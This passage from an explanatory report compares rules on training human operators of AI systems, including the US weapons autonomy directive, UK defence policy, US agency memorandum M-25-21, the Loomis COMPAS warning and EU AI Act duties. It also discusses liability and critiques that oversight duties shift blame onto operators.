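The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the directive also requires adequate training so that commanders and operators understand what the weapon's autonomous functions can and can't do in realistic conditions. The armed forces must review this training periodically.

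The weapon's interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators". Because this wording makes training part of the standard, a display that confuses beginners can still comply if people with the right training understand it.

In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security, a law and policy site, published proposals for clearer definitions. A Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would put the requirement for human judgement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

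*Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should also cover the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. This could matter for explanations, because when software recommends a target, an operator might have to judge the reasons for the recommendation.

JSP 936 contains the UK Ministry of Defence's instructions on AI. The Cove, an Australian Army website, dates version 1.1 to November 2024 and gives its standard as "appropriate human oversight". The ministry's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, is more specific about understanding. The relevant people must have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs, designers must build in ways to achieve this, and staff must be suitably trained and competent. The policy accepts that some systems are hard to explain fully, but requires that the ministry be able to audit either the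 system or its outputs.

The British policy mentions outputs, so it comes closer than the American directive to requiring that operators understand individual decisions. Both rely on the word "appropriate", so someone still has to decide what each system's operators need to know. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that policies should name the particular system and specify whether it advises, recommends or acts. An analyst reading an AI summary of intelligence reports and an officer approving a recommended target face different kinds of error, so a single course on "military AI" probably wouldn't prepare either of them well.

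### Labels on a simulated battlefield

Militaries are interested in such systems partly because they assume that AI helps soldiers make better decisions. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested this assumption for the Australian Army in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*. In their 2024 experiments, participants saw simulated battlefield scenes and chose whether to shoot. In some conditions, a commercial AI system called Athena labelled objects on the screen with categories such as "building", "vehicle" or "person".

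The labels had no significant effect, good or bad, on people's choices, at least in fairly simple situations where participants felt confident in what they could see for themselves. The researchers conclude that some of the worry about such systems is premature and some of the optimism may be unfounded.

This is a reason to doubt that labels alone will make soldiers' decisions more ethical, but it is weaker evidence about training. The experiments compared labels with no labels, so they don't show what training adds. A label is also an output, not an explanation, since it shows the soldier that the system has classified something as a vehicle but not why. People who can see a target clearly have little need to rely on a label, but someone looking at a blurred drone image might rely on it heavily, and military training duties are meant for cases like that. The case for those duties therefore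 rests more on caution, and on findings from medicine and industry, than on tests with soldiers.

### US federal agencies

The White House budget office set rules for civilian agencies in April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must give the people who operate such systems enough training, assessment and oversight to interpret the output, act on it and manage the risks. The training should be periodic and specific to the system.

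As written, this is the most complete of the civilian duties, because it combines training, assessment and renewal. But each agency decides what counts as sufficient, and its chief AI officer can waive the requirements for a particular use. Agencies had a year to comply, so the rules have had little time to produce results.

### A written warning to judges

*State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case, created a much more limited duty. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting and received a six-year prison sentence. The judge had referred to his high-risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Its developer treated the method as a trade secret, so Loomis could not find out how the program had weighed the facts about him.

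The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using the scores but ordered that reports containing them carry a written warning. It must tell judges, among other things, that:

- the method is secret
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals
- some studies have questioned whether the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk
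- nobody has validated the program for Wisconsin's population

No one is required to teach judges what to do with this information. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and received few answers.

There is little direct evidence on whether the warning changes sentences. A 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* predicted that it would not make judges much more sceptical, partly because it doesn't explain how serious the criticisms are and judges can't evaluate them. The spacecraft experiment also suggests this. In the second trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians did better with cues that included a rating of the advice on each case. The Wisconsin warning is the same in every file, so it can't help a judge tell which scores are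 reliable.

The court's other conditions may be more effective. Judges can't use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Requiring other reasons resembles checking an explanation against separate evidence, but a judge who has already seen the score can easily find reasons that agree with it.

### The rules compared

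| Rule | Training or information | Test of competence | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules (not yet in force) | Information from the provider, trained staff from the deployer | Competence required, but no test specified | No automatic retraining |
| EU Article 4 | Support for AI literacy, in any format | Not required | German regulator recommends refreshers |
| US weapons directive (2023) | Training | No common pass mark | Periodic review of training |
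| UK defence policy (2022) | Training | Competence required, but no test specified | No set trigger |
| US civilian agencies (2025) | Training | Assessment required, in a form the agency chooses | Periodic training, with no link to updates |
| *Loomis* warning | Information only | None | None |

None of these rules sets a standard that an operator has to meet, and a weak test would satisfy most of them. Suppose an employer requires operators to catch 80 per cent of the AI's wrong answers in a test. If the test contains five wrong answers, an operator who catches only half of them on average has a 19 per cent chance of passing. With 20 wrong answers, the chance falls below 1 per cent. The employer therefore needs to know how many wrong answers the test contained to judge how reliable a certificate is.

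The rules are weakest on updates. Article 13 requires instructions to list changes the provider planned in advance, and Article 26 implies that staff need the training needed for the current version. But no rule in the table requires new training for a new version in proportion to what has changed, like the differences training that pilots receive.

### Liability for a misleading explanation

If a heatmap draws a doctor's attention to the wrong part of a scan and the doctor misses a tumour, the AI Act doesn't decide who compensates the patient. Once Article 26 applies, a hospital that left the system to untrained staff could be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but none of that money would go to the patient. The Commission proposed a separate law on AI liability in 2022 but dropped it in 2025.

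The EU's new Product Liability Directive will cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries and property damage that a defective product causes, even if they were not negligent. Courts will consider a product's presentation and instructions when they decide whether it is defective, so a misleading explanation could plausibly count against the manufacturer. The manufacturer can't reduce what it owes an injured patient by showing that a doctor also made a mistake. But the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help someone who was refused a loan because a bank clerk trusted a bad explanation.

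The patient could also claim that the doctor was negligent, and if the claim succeeds, the employer usually has to pay. The doctor can blame the hospital if training records show that it never provided the promised course, but has less of an excuse if they show that the doctor took a course on automation bias the month before.

Soldiers and commanders remain responsible under the law of war for how they use a weapon, whatever its display showed. American judges cannot be sued for damages over their sentences, so a defendant who thinks a judge misused a risk score has to appeal.

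### Whether the duties shift blame onto operators

Critics argue that duties like these protect organisations more than the public. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what such policies ask of them, and that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable.

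Even good operators can be blamed for an accident on the strength of their training records. Suppose the pump system raises ten alarms in a shift, two of them false, and a well-trained operator catches 80 per cent of the false ones. Over 200 shifts, the operator will still accept about 80 false alarms. If shutting down the pump in response to one of them causes an accident, investigators will concentrate on that alarm, and the employer can produce a certificate showing that the operator had been trained to recognise false alarms.

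The law places these duties on organisations. Article 26 requires authority and support as well as training, so an employer that trains operators but punishes them for overriding the system, or gives them ten seconds per case, would be in breach. If the duty were abolished, the same operator would still be in the control room when something went wrong, but with less preparation.

This reply is convincing where a rule requires competence and somebody checks it, but much less so where the organisation only has to pass on information. The *Loomis* warning lists problems that judges can't investigate, yet they remain responsible for the result. A duty to keep overseers "aware" of automation bias could have the same effect.

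Green proposes that agencies show that human oversight works before they rely on it. For the pump, the plant could insert known errors among ordinary alarms and count how many its trained operators catch at their normal workload. If they catch only a few, the plant can't treat their oversight as a safeguard and must either get the supplier to improve the system or stop using it for that job.
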